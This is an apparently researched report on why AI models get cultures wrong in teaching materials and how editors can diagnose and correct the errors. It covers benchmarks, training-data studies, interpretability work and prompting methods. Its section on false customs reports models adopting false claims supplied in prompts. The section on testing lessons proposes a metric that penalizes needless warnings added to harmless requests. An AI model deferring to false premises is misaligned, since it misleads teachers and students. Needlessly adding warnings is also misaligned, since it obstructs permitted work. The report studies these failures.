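### Fluent answers built on a false premise

The open-ended answers in the Igbo study from October 2026 resemble the explanations that teachers request. In one question, the model has to explain what a family understands when a kola nut, which Igbo hosts share with guests, breaks into exactly five parts. A native-speaking linguist gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for truth, cultural depth, language quality and suitability to the situation.

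Uzor and colleagues found that four of the eight models averaged about 3 points out of 8. Only about 0.2 of those points were for truth and depth, and the rest were for language and fit. The four models' language scores were between 1.74 and 2.00, close to the maximum, but their truth scores were at most 0.10. These models wrote well but were mostly wrong about Igbo culture, and anyone who saw only the total might think they were partly right.

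Each of the 1,415 answers received the same score for truth as for depth. Uzor and colleagues argue that this is how cultural knowledge works, because rich detail in a false answer is only "elaboration on a false premise." For example, an Igbo proverb in the study teaches that people share resources first within the extended family and then within the smaller household. One wrong option in the multiple-choice version says that everyone should get an equal individual portion, regardless of the family hierarchy. A model that started a lesson from that reading could add a story about three cousins dividing a harvest, a discussion of fairness and a role play, and each would take the class further from what the proverb means.

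The argument is convincing for false answers, but it doesn't explain the identical scores for true ones. An answer can be correct but shallow, such as one accurate sentence about the kola nut with no explanation. Such an answer should score higher for truth than for depth, but no answer did. The linguist may have treated the two measures as one, or may never have seen a correct but shallow answer. Either way, the depth score added no information in this study, and a reviewer who uses the same scale should check truth first and score depth only for correct answers.

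Even when the questions were in English, the linguist classified 93 percent of the answers mainly as invented and 4 percent as correct. For most models, asking in Igbo mainly made the language of the answers worse, since the English answers already contained little correct knowledge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average score for truth rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 in Igbo.

The models tested are weak by current standards: the strongest were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Llama models are from 2024. There were only 59 different questions, and one linguist scored all the answers, so a second might have been more generous. The 4 percent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a current chatbot. The lesson about scoring is more lasting, because newer models write even more fluently, which makes a wrong starting point harder to notice.

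### What a test of teaching tasks rewards

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 tasks from teaching English as a second language. Oxford University Press released the benchmark in July 2026. Models plan lessons and courses, write assessments, give feedback and advise teachers. More than 90 percent of the tasks name a country, and 121 countries appear in total. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 85.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 at 84.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 83.4.

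Each task has a list of criteria, and a model judge decides whether the response meets each one. Most criteria earn points, but a few are penalties:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ all the points available

A response loses points if it doesn't suit local cultural sensitivities, such as those about food, relationships, appearance or holidays. The penalty is 10 points if the response is for a learner and 5 if it is for a teacher. Individual tasks can also have their own penalties, such as one for mentioning pork in a Muslim setting.

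The effect is easiest to see in one of the published tasks, a 45-minute lesson for teenagers about AI and music. Its criteria are worth 68 points. A plan that met every criterion but contained something culturally offensive would lose 5 points and score 63 out of 68, or 93 percent. A plan with no cultural problem but unrealistic timings would lose 6 points and score 91 percent. The offensive plan would rank above that plan and above the leading model's average.

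The smaller penalty for teachers' material makes some sense, because a teacher can catch a mistake before the class sees it. But about 71 percent of the tasks come from teachers, and students eventually see much of what teachers request. An offensive detail in a reading passage does the same harm whether a student or a teacher asked for the passage.

All nine models broke the cultural rule at least sometimes. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that penalties have little effect on the overall score, because most tasks have few penalties and models seldom trigger them. They plan a separate benchmark for safety problems.

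A rare penalty could mean that the models make few cultural errors, or that the judge misses them. The general rule doesn't specify what would be offensive in a particular place, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often has to rely on its own knowledge. If it overlooked the Friday fast, it would approve the pizza party. It agreed with experienced practitioners on about nine in ten criteria, but that figure covers everything from grammar explanations to lesson timings. The researchers don't report its accuracy on cultural problems separately, and in the study of marked texts, model judges missed about half or more of such errors.

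The human checks don't fill this gap. The 221 practitioners who reviewed a sample of the tasks lived in 45 countries, so at least 76 of the 121 countries had no local reviewer. The researchers also assigned tasks by professional expertise rather than country, so an Italian assessment specialist might have reviewed a task set in Vietnam.

None of the general criteria in *L2-Bench* gives credit for including a group or describing it accurately, so a lesson with no cultural content could get full marks. *L2-Bench* is a good way for publishers of English courses to compare models on lesson structure, but a high score isn't evidence that the lessons are culturally sound.

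### Does any benchmark score the cultural quality of lessons?

Edgell and colleagues review many other tests of AI in education, but none they describe directly scores the cultural quality of lessons. One covers the safety of lesson materials, another gender bias in feedback, and others tutoring or knowledge of teaching methods. The review isn't exhaustive, so a suitable benchmark may exist elsewhere.

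Earlier work has done some parts of this testing, such as counting the multicultural content in civics plans and checking the accuracy of the Indian stories. *XL-SafetyBench* measures whether a model notices a problem but doesn't score the rest of the reply.

### What a test of lessons would need

Teachers from the community should write the test requests in the words they would really use, without mentioning the cultural point being tested. Outsiders can easily write a question that makes no sense for the community. Uzor and colleagues found that BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge, asks about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

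**A version with no problem.** The tester sends the same pizza request for a Thursday outside any fasting season. This shows whether the model recognizes the conflict or just adds warnings to anything set in Ethiopia. A simple score is

useful noticing = share of real conflicts handled − share of harmless requests with a needless warning or change

A model that responds to 90 percent of the conflicts and 70 percent of the harmless requests scores 20 points. One that responds to 60 percent of the conflicts and 5 percent of the harmless requests scores 55, and most teachers would find it more useful. Changing the menu should count as handling the conflict, even if the model doesn't explain the change.

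**A direct question about each point** shows whether a model that orders the cheese lacks the fact or failed to use it, which a publisher needs to know before trying to fix the problem.

At least two readers from the community should judge the finished lesson without knowing which model wrote it. They should record false statements, stereotypes and important omissions separately from the quality of the teaching. A combined score would repeat the weakness of *L2-Bench*, where good structure can outweigh an offensive detail. It is better to set a minimum for accuracy, so that a lesson with a false central claim fails however good its activities are.

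The test should cover enough different cultural points. One hundred requests, each about a different custom, are much better evidence than five requests about each of 20 customs. The test should also include some whole teaching units, to check whether the material leaves out any groups.

A test should include lessons by human writers for comparison, which the Indian study lacked. Readers should judge both sets of lessons the same way, without knowing who wrote them.

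A publisher can start with 20 customs from one community, which takes 40 requests including the harmless versions. That is too few to rank two similar models but enough to find out whether a model misses most of the conflicts, and editors will learn what to look for from the failed lessons.

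## Finding out why a model gets a culture wrong

A model may put cheese in a party plan for an Ethiopian Orthodox fast day for several reasons. Its training data may have contained little about the fast, or mostly tourists' accounts of it. The model may have misinterpreted a request in Amharic, or it may have learned the fasting rules but failed to apply them when planning food for thirty children. Post-training may have rewarded the most common kind of party plan, or the teacher may not have mentioned Addis Ababa. The menu alone doesn't show which of these happened, and the right fix depends on the cause. Rewording a request can't supply a fact the model never learned, and collecting new training data is unnecessary if the teacher only had to name the city.

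### What the training text is about

In June 2026 Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, published labels for 5.6 million samples from public training datasets. A language model had labeled each sample by topic, by the kind of cultural content in it and by the place it was about. For pretraining, the researchers used CulturaX, a huge collection of web pages. English makes up a little under half of the full collection. These are the places that came up most in its cultural texts, for five languages:

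| Language of the text | Most common places |
|---|---|
| English | United States 18.1%, India 8.3%, United Kingdom 4.5% |
| Spanish | Spain 31.5%, Mexico 13.5%, Argentina 12.5% |
| Arabic | Egypt 18.7%, Saudi Arabia 10.8%, Morocco 5.7% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74.1%, Portugal 10.7%, United States 1.3% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73.4%, Türkiye 2.9%, Eritrea 2.4% |

Spain appears more than twice as often as Mexico in the Spanish texts, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. A Mexican publisher who asks in Spanish for a story about "a school" is therefore using a model that was probably trained on more text about schools in Spain than in Mexico.

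The ranking across all languages is less useful because the researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so English was only about an eighth of their sample. India came first, and only one African place made the top 50. A model trained on the full collection would learn from far more text about the United States than this ranking suggests.

The place labels are fairly reliable. In English, the labeling model's agreement with people was 0.94 for place, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.27 for the kind of cultural content.

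A place label doesn't show who wrote the text. An Ethiopian priest's page about the churches of Lalibela and a tourist's blog post about them are both labeled Ethiopia, so these figures can't measure how much a model learned from outsiders. The evidence that outsiders' writing caused a model's mistakes is indirect. One sign is a text full of details that foreigners already know, like the filter coffee that repeatedly woke people up in the Indian stories. Another would be a cliché that appears when the model writes in English but not in the local language, though weak command of either language could also produce that difference.

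### When the language is the problem

Models score unevenly across languages, and a low score in Telugu could mean that a model knows little about Telugu speakers or that it reads Telugu badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these two explanations. They tested 79 models in 13 languages on general multiple-choice questions, which need no local knowledge, and cultural ones, which come mostly from local exams and similar sources. Each model answered both sets in English and in the local language.

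The two sets differ in difficulty, so the researchers couldn't simply compare percentages. They used a formula from educational testing called an item-response model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. If ability is one point higher the chance is 73 percent, and if it is one point lower the chance is 27 percent. Each question has one difficulty, whichever language it is in. Each model gets a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, and from these the researchers calculated three gaps:

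global gap = ability on general questions in the local language − the same in English

local gap = ability on cultural questions in the local language − the same in English

knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The global gap is meant to capture how well a model handles the language. The local gap mixes that with any benefit of asking about a culture in its own language, and the subtraction is meant to leave only the benefit. These are the averages, from the languages with the least digital text to those with the most:

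| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. If a model answers half of the general questions and half of the cultural questions correctly in English, the global gap of −1.22 lowers its score on the general questions to 23 percent in Telugu or Nepali. Its score on the cultural questions falls only to 43 percent, whereas poor command of the language alone would lower both scores equally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can reach local facts more easily through the local language, and that weak language skills hide this advantage. English still gave slightly better results overall,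 so a teacher in Kathmandu doesn't gain accuracy by switching to Nepali.

### Could translation explain the result?

The general questions started out in English and had to be translated into each local language. The cultural questions started out in the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Every translation loses something. Here the loss makes the local language look worse on general questions and English look worse on cultural ones, and both errors raise the knowledge gap:

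measured knowledge gap = true gap + loss on general questions + loss on cultural questions

If the true gap for Telugu and Nepali is zero, the two translation losses must add up to 0.95. If they are equal, each is about 0.48, enough to take a model from 50 percent to 38 percent correct, which would be a lot for careful translations. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and found serious errors in none of the Telugu ones and 7 percent of the Nepali ones, and the researchers removed every question with a flawed translation. They describe the general questions as high-quality translations but don't report checking the Telugu and Nepali versions themselves. Translation loss could therefore easily explain part of the 0.95, but it could explain all of it only if the general questions read quite badly in Telugu and Nepali.

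Guessing could shift the result in the same direction, because the formula doesn't correct for it. If the cultural questions were harder, scores in both languages would be closer to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the gap between them would shrink for reasons unrelated to culture. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35 percent or less on any set, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

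Comparisons between models are more convincing, because every model was tested on the same translations. The six models from Chinese developers had a knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the rest. A bad translation would hurt both groups, so it can't easily explain that difference. Similar comparisons suggest that command of the language matters. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic had an average global gap of −0.42, while general models on the same languages averaged about −0.77. The adapted models all did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English, but the Persian and Arabic ones had slightly smaller knowledge gaps than general models. Their extra training seems to have improved their Persian and Arabic more than their access to local facts.

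### Facts a model has stored but doesn't recall

Most models could answer quiz questions about details they had got wrong in the Indian stories. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and having it fill in the missing words or answer a question there. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first show, and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. To pass the recall test, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly in most of its eight attempts.

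GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34 percent. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of facts from little-read pages and 99.5 percent of those from popular pages, but it recalled only 63 percent of the stored rare facts, compared with 85 percent of the stored popular ones. When models could reason at length before answering, the share they failed to recall fell to 11 or 12 percent.

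The recall test is strict, since a model fails it if it always answers in one direction but not the other. The facts come from an encyclopedia that developers almost certainly train on. A local custom that nobody has written down can't be in the model, and even written customs may have appeared only once or twice in the training data, so 95 percent is far too optimistic for local culture. Still, the result shows that a wrong answer from a large model is poor evidence that it lacks the fact.

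The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the largest, so a publisher that runs a small model on its own computers should suspect missing knowledge first.

### How post-training favors the typical

The clearest way to see what post-training does is to compare a model with its base model, the version before post-training. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) did this for several families of models, using questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. After post-training, models gave the American answer more often when asked in languages other than English. But they also became more even-handed among countries that share a language.

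Raters' taste is one likely reason for the narrowing. According to earlier research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose a rater compares two accurate wedding stories, one with a white dress and one in which the groom pretends to leave for Kashi. The first may read more smoothly to someone who has seen many like it. Each such choice makes the model a little more likely to write about a white dress next time. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people doesn't help, because they share the preference.

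Raters differ in what they find typical, so a panel in Chennai might well have preferred the groom. To prove that raters' cultures shape the result, researchers would have to train copies of one model on ratings from different countries and compare them. Neither of these studies did that, so for now the influence of raters' cultures remains a reasonable suspicion.

The narrowing also varies between models. Some lose most of their variety while learning from sample answers and others while learning from ratings, and a few end up more varied than the human writing they should match. In one case, Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traced a clichéd story pattern with a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

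Post-training data may also contain less about culture than pretraining data. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65 percent of the pretraining texts, but in only 12 percent of a set of sample requests, 18 percent of a set used with ratings and under 1 percent of a set for training reasoning. The drop is real but probably smaller than it looks, because they labeled whole web pages in the pretraining data and only the users' requests in the other sets. A request for a wedding speech may not mention culture even if the answer contains a lot of it. Subject matter explains much of the rest of the drop, since mathematics alone makes up 42 percent of the sample requests. The share can be much higher, as in Aya, a dataset written by volunteers in many countries, where it is 68 percent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much cultural knowledge a model loses during post-training.

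### Sameness in mathematics problems and essay comments

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of narrowing in school material, though it does not concern culture. It compares the output of six models with two collections of human work: 1,477 problems from a well-regarded American mathematics curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays. The models were given the same unit descriptions and essays.

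The researchers measured similarity in wording by counting the short runs of words that two texts share. For similarity in meaning, they turned each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists. On average, the models' texts were 78 percent more alike in wording and 51 percent more alike in meaning than the human ones.

They also sorted the material by what students had to do. Of the teachers' comments, 48 percent called for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 73 percent of the models' comments. In mathematics, 49 percent of the human-written problems required students to compute something, compared with 81 percent of the models' problems. Problems that have students find the flaw in someone's reasoning, or match an equation to its graph, each made up less than 1 percent of the models' problems.

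Part of the gap in mathematics may come from how the two sets of problems were made. A curriculum's writers plan their problems together to avoid repeats, while each model problem came from a separate request. The researchers also had models write 20 varied responses at a time, which gave them the same chance to avoid repeats. Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems then became as varied in meaning as the human ones. Across the models, however, computation still made up 64 percent of problems, and the rarest kinds stayed about as rare. Much of the new variety in the leading models' problems was in the numbers used.

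Training on human examples didn't broaden the range either. The researchers trained two small models on half of the mathematics units and half of the writing assignments. Of the acceptable problems, 96 percent still required students to compute or construct something, such as a graph. The essay comments did change, but partly because the models overused stock questions like "Why is this relevant?" After one kind of training, a quarter of the comments were inaccurate or irrelevant.

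This study didn't test base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the sameness. The human material was already lopsided, and the models exaggerated it. In cultural content too, whatever is most common in the training material may become even more common in the output, and a request for variety may change only the surface. An editor who asks for twenty different family stories could get twenty sets of surnames and dishes but the same two-parent household, quarrel and reconciliation each time. Nobody has tested this for culture in the way Tan and colleagues did for mathematics, but an editor can test it by removing the names and dishes and comparing what is left.

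### When the request leaves out the setting

A Japanese speaker who asks GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is gets the answer "orange." Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and the model answers "green" if the question mentions Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* measured how much such context matters in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most models did more than 10 percentage points worse without that context, and one did 68 points worse in Bengali.

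Those figures mix two causes, because they compare an English question that names the country with a local-language question that doesn't. A model with poor Bengali would show a gap even if the missing country made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a coin, in front of the question, and much of the gap disappeared. A word like that can't improve a model's Bengali, so the missing country must have caused a good part of the gap.

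Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models often assume the American answer. They asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages about things like emergency numbers, tax years and first presidents. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 percent of replies. It should have appeared in about 26 percent, because some other countries share it (the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States).

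The 50 percent figure overstates the harm because it counts every reply that includes the American answer. In 17.5 percent of replies, the model gave the right local answer and needlessly added the American one, which would clutter a worksheet. In 6.5 percent, it gave the American answer instead of the local one, which would make the worksheet wrong. Among countries that share a language, models tended to give answers from the larger or richer ones, so a class in Bolivia or Haiti is more likely than one in Spain or France to get another country's facts.

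### Looking inside a model

The studies described so far infer causes from a model's answers. Some researchers instead examine how the model computes those answers. Each token's embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, passes through a series of steps called layers. Each layer revises the numbers using the tokens that came before. Researchers can read these numbers, change them, or stop one part of a text from affecting another.

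The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because each helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that makes them easier to read. It learns to rewrite each list of numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary (hence "sparse"), and to rebuild the original list from those entries. Nobody specifies what the entries should mean, but many respond to one recognizable thing.

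In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries and nations through small open models and looked for entries that helped tell the places apart. One entry responded to olives and olive oil, and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Türkiye. Another responded to tea and was active for 18 of the 22, most strongly for England, China and Türkiye. They averaged the entries to give each place a profile.

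They then gave a Gemma model creative writing prompts that named no setting and found which country's profile was closest to each response. The closest was the United States for 33 percent of responses and the United Kingdom for 27 percent. The combined 60 percent doesn't mean that most of the stories were recognizably American or British, because even a bland story that could happen anywhere has a closest profile, and the prompts seem to have been in English.

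Adding a profile can also change what a model writes. For example, the researchers added the Thai profile to the model's internal numbers as it wrote, without mentioning Thailand in the request. Two models acting as judges compared the results with responses to a request that named the country. Across all 22 places, they found the altered responses more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. The altered responses won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 of 25 for Egypt. Because the procedure adds no facts in words, a win suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

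The size of that win is less trustworthy because, for each country, the researchers looked for the weakest setting that outscored naming the country. Some of the advantage therefore comes from how they picked the setting. On a broader test that isn't about culture, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders still didn't quite match an ordinary written instruction.

### What happens when the request contains a false custom

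In Indonesia, people usually put a wrapped present aside and open it later. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 situations around customs like this one in 75 countries. Three open models gave advice when the prompt named no country, when it named the country, and when it named the country and included a true or false statement of the custom.

Between 40 and 52 percent of the answers matched the documented custom when no country was named. Naming the country raised this to between 58 and 75 percent, and stating the true custom as well raised it above 90 percent. Stating a false custom instead lowered it to 16 percent for Gemma, 18 percent for Llama and 43 percent for Qwen. Naming the United States changed the internal numbers less than naming any other country, which also suggests that the model assumes an American setting by default.

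The researchers then looked at cases that the models got right when only the country was named. When a false custom was added, Llama still answered correctly in 26 percent of these cases and Gemma in 18 percent. When the researchers stopped the rest of the text from drawing on the false statement in any layer, the figures rose to 89 and 86 percent. This rise is expected, and so is little evidence that the models recovered lost knowledge, because blocking a sentence in every layer is nearly the same as deleting it. Blocking the sentence only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 was more informative. It produced 73 percent of the full effect, which shows that the false claim changes the answer at one stage partway through the model.

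How the claim was presented mattered more than whether it was true. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the documented custom:

| How the false custom was presented | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| As a plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| As a statement the user then doubts | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

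All three models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, which may be better at resisting false claims in a prompt. The customs all come from one reference work, the Cultural Atlas, and the prompts were all in English. Still, if a teacher writes "in Indonesia, where guests love to watch their presents being opened", many models will probably treat the claim as true.

### Tracing one wrong sentence

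Suppose an editor asks a chatbot, in Indonesian, for a short story about a girl's birthday party. The story includes the sentence "Rina tore open each present while the guest who had brought it watched." A reader in Bandung marks it as wrong for a family like Rina's. The editor can look for the cause in four steps, using a new conversation for each question:

1. Ask about the custom directly, in English: "At a birthday party in Indonesia, when are presents usually opened?"
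2. Ask the same question in Indonesian, still naming the country.
3. Give the model a short, reliable description of the custom and ask for the story again.
4. Send the original request ten more times, then ten times with "in Bandung" added.

The direct questions shouldn't hint at the answer, since models tend to accept what they are told. It is also worth asking each one several times and going by the majority. The first two steps separate most of the causes:

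| In English | In Indonesian | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the fact but didn't use it in the story |
| Right | Wrong | Weak command of Indonesian |
| Wrong | Right | The model reaches the fact more easily in Indonesian |
| Wrong | Wrong | The fact is missing, or stored but hard to recall |

If both answers are wrong, the editor can turn on the chatbot's reasoning mode and ask again. In the Wikipedia study, models used reasoning to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't directly recall, and at most about 20 percent of those they hadn't stored. A right answer after reasoning therefore suggests that the model had stored the fact, while a wrong answer could mean either that it hadn't or that it still couldn't recall it.

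Step 3 shows whether the model can use the fact when given it. If the presents are put aside in the new story, the editor has a fix but still doesn't know whether the model had the fact before, because it would probably have followed a false description too. If Rina still tears off the paper, adding more sources is unlikely to help. The model may have misread the description, or the usual birthday scene may be overriding it.

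The repeated requests in step 4 show whether the missing setting caused the mistake. If Rina opens the presents at once in nine of the first ten stories but in only one of the ten set in Bandung, the missing setting was the cause. If she does so in only one of the first ten, the original sentence was an occasional slip with no single cause to fix, so the editor has to check every story. Ten stories are too few to rule out an occasional mistake.

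If the model answers the direct question correctly but makes the mistake in all twenty stories, the mistake is a strong habit, not evidence that the model has learned that every Indonesian family does what the stories describe. A model with only a slight preference for one option can still choose it almost every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94 percent of calls.

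An editor can't tell from a chatbot alone whether such a habit comes from pretraining or post-training. With an open model whose developer also publishes the base version, the editor can give both versions the opening of the story and have each continue it twenty times. If the base model often puts the presents on a side table and the finished model almost never does, post-training is the likely cause.

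## Correcting the material with better prompts, sources and training

After finding the likely cause of a mistake like the one in Rina's birthday story, an editor can choose a correction that addresses that cause.

| Cause of the error | Correction to try first | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| The request left out the setting | Name the place, the period and the group | Facts the model lacks |
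| The model has the fact but doesn't use it | State the custom, or have the model list relevant customs before it writes | A custom that the teacher has wrong |
| The fact is missing or hard to recall | Supply a reliable local document | A story that still reads like an outsider's |
| The model writes the language badly | Choose a model that handles the language better | Gaps in local knowledge |
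| One viewpoint crowds out the others | Name the viewpoints to include | Errors in how the model describes them |

### Naming the place and the group

Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or group its answer is for. It helps most where models do worst by default. Arif and colleagues found that when the request named no country, advice matched the documented custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

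Naming a country in the prompt also changes the values a model expresses, though not always by the right amount. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with survey results from six countries, and cultural prompting brought seven of them closer to those results overall. Two models seem to have moved too far, and both adapted poorly to most non-Western cultures. In a story, this kind of overcorrection might produce a Japanese boy who bows in every scene.

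The effect of a prompt also depends on its language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), prompts that named the United States or China reduced the distance between model and survey answers by 18.7 percent in English but only 4.9 percent in Simplified Chinese. GPT-4.1's answers were already close to Chinese survey answers when the question was in Chinese, so a prompt had less distance to close. The smaller reduction is therefore not a reason for teachers to avoid Chinese.

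These results come from questionnaires, which are very different from lessons. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gains varied with the wording, the model and the country, and it tested only short answers in English.

There is less evidence from teaching material, and it is less encouraging. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts rated AI-written lesson plans meant to be culturally responsive. The plans scored higher for relevance to the local context (3.4) than for awareness of bias (3.05) and tended to rely more on standard templates than on cultural content, especially in science and mathematics. In *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, a South African teacher took general ideas about Shakespeare from a chatbot and added her own local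 comparison with cultures that do not allow divorce.

### A weak request and a better one

A teacher in Whanganui, New Zealand, wants a reading passage about the Māori New Year, which falls in midwinter. Most of the country calls it Matariki, after the star cluster also known as the Pleiades, but many iwi (tribes) around Whanganui look for the star Puanga instead.

> Write a reading passage about how Māori celebrate New Year.

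This request will probably produce a passage about Matariki. Every sentence in it could be true of Māori elsewhere and still puzzle a child whose grandmother talks about Puanga, the star some iwi use instead to mark the new year.

> Write a 300-word reading passage for nine-year-olds in Whanganui about a Māori family getting ready for Puanga this winter. They live in town, and the younger child mostly cares about breakfast. Use only customs from the notes I'll send you. Before you write, ask me up to three questions about anything that would change the story. Afterward, list each custom next to the sentence in the notes that supports it.

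The second request names the town and the star, sets the story in the present, and gives one child something to think about besides the festival. It also asks for clarifying questions, because models seldom ask any on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognized an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. For example, "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" could be a request for a translation or a question about a cultural symbol.

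Models asked even fewer questions when they were given retrieved text, so the teacher should share the notes only after the model has asked its questions.

The model may still pack every custom in the notes into 300 words, so that the family seems to do nothing else. It may also list a supporting sentence that isn't in the notes, which the teacher can catch only by checking them. And if the teacher is wrong about which star local families look for, the model will probably repeat the error without flagging it.

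When a teacher doesn't know a subject well, it is safer to have the model state the relevant cultural background first and use it in a separate step. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. Its first step writes up to three statements of background or reports that none is needed, and its instructions forbid guessing anyone's culture from a name or language. The second step uses the statements to answer the question. A teacher can do the same by hand, for example by asking the model "Which customs might affect a class party in Addis Ababa on a Friday in November?" and having a colleague from the city check the short list it produces before it plans any food.

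### Several viewpoints in one answer

A request for "several perspectives" leaves the choice of perspectives to the model. In *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) set the list in advance: Western, Eastern, Islamic, African, Latin American, Indigenous, South Asian and "Others." With help from university educators, they wrote 47 questions on subjects from mathematics and lab work to ethics and history.

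First, four models answered the questions with no special instructions. They then answered with standing instructions based on "multiplexity," an idea with roots in Islamic thought that accepts intuition and revelation as sources of knowledge alongside reason and observation. In the third version, the researchers used a team of GPT-4o agents. Each agent was told to answer from one cultural viewpoint, and a final agent combined their answers.

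GPT-4o also did the scoring. It picked out the references to each perspective, and the researchers calculated each perspective's share, which they call the Perspectives Distribution Score:

share = references to one perspective ÷ references to all perspectives

They then measured how even the eight shares were, using a formula called normalized entropy:

evenness = −(the sum of share × log(share) for all the perspectives) ÷ log(8)

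An answer with 80 references has an evenness of 100 percent if each of the eight perspectives gets ten, and 22 percent if 73 are Western and the other seven perspectives get one each.

| | No instructions | Multiplex instructions | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 28% | 98% |
| Average of four models | 3.25% | 19% | Not tested |

The researchers report a rise from 3.25 to 98 percent, but the first figure is an average of four models and the second is for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o's own score rose by about as much, from 2 to 98 percent. By the formula, a score of 2 percent means that more than 99 percent of the references were to a single perspective.

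The procedure nearly guarantees the 98 percent score, because the instructions have each agent write its own passage, to a set length, before the last agent combines them. The score mostly shows that the last agent included every passage. It doesn't measure accuracy, and an answer with one invented proverb from each region could score 100 percent. The agents also had no outside sources, so the "Indigenous" agent could draw only on information already in GPT-4o. The method can still be useful when a model has the information but doesn't include it unprompted, as with Indigenous forestry in Waddington's test.

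Equal shares are also a strange target for most lessons. A unit on the Treaty of Waitangi doesn't need to spend one-eighth of its content on Latin America. The categories overlap as well, since a Muslim family in Lahore counts as both Islamic and South Asian.

GPT-4o also classified the tone toward each culture as positive, neutral or negative, and found no negative sentiment in the agents' combined answers. Mushtaq and colleagues treat this as a success, and suggest that even a neutral tone may show a lack of regard. In a history lesson, the absence of negative sentiment could be a warning sign. An account of the 1947 partition of India that was positive about everyone would have to leave out who killed whom and why families on both sides still grieve. A teacher who tries this method should read the separate answers before the model combines them, because disagreements are easiest to see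 there.

### Moving a lesson from one region to another

In *AdaPT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first showed six teachers and two education experts in China a tool that wrote lesson plans from scratch. It didn't suit the teachers, who mostly revise plans that a school already has. The researchers then built AdaPT, which revises an existing plan for a different class or region.

The teacher uploads the plan and describes the new class in ordinary words. The software turns the description into a profile of the students' knowledge, interests, equipment and local conditions, and the teacher can correct the profile. The software also looks up the matching national curriculum standards, rewrites the plan's goals and tasks, and shows each change beside the original with a reason. In one example, it adapts a plan from a big city for a rural school and replaces examples about urban transport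 with ones about farming.

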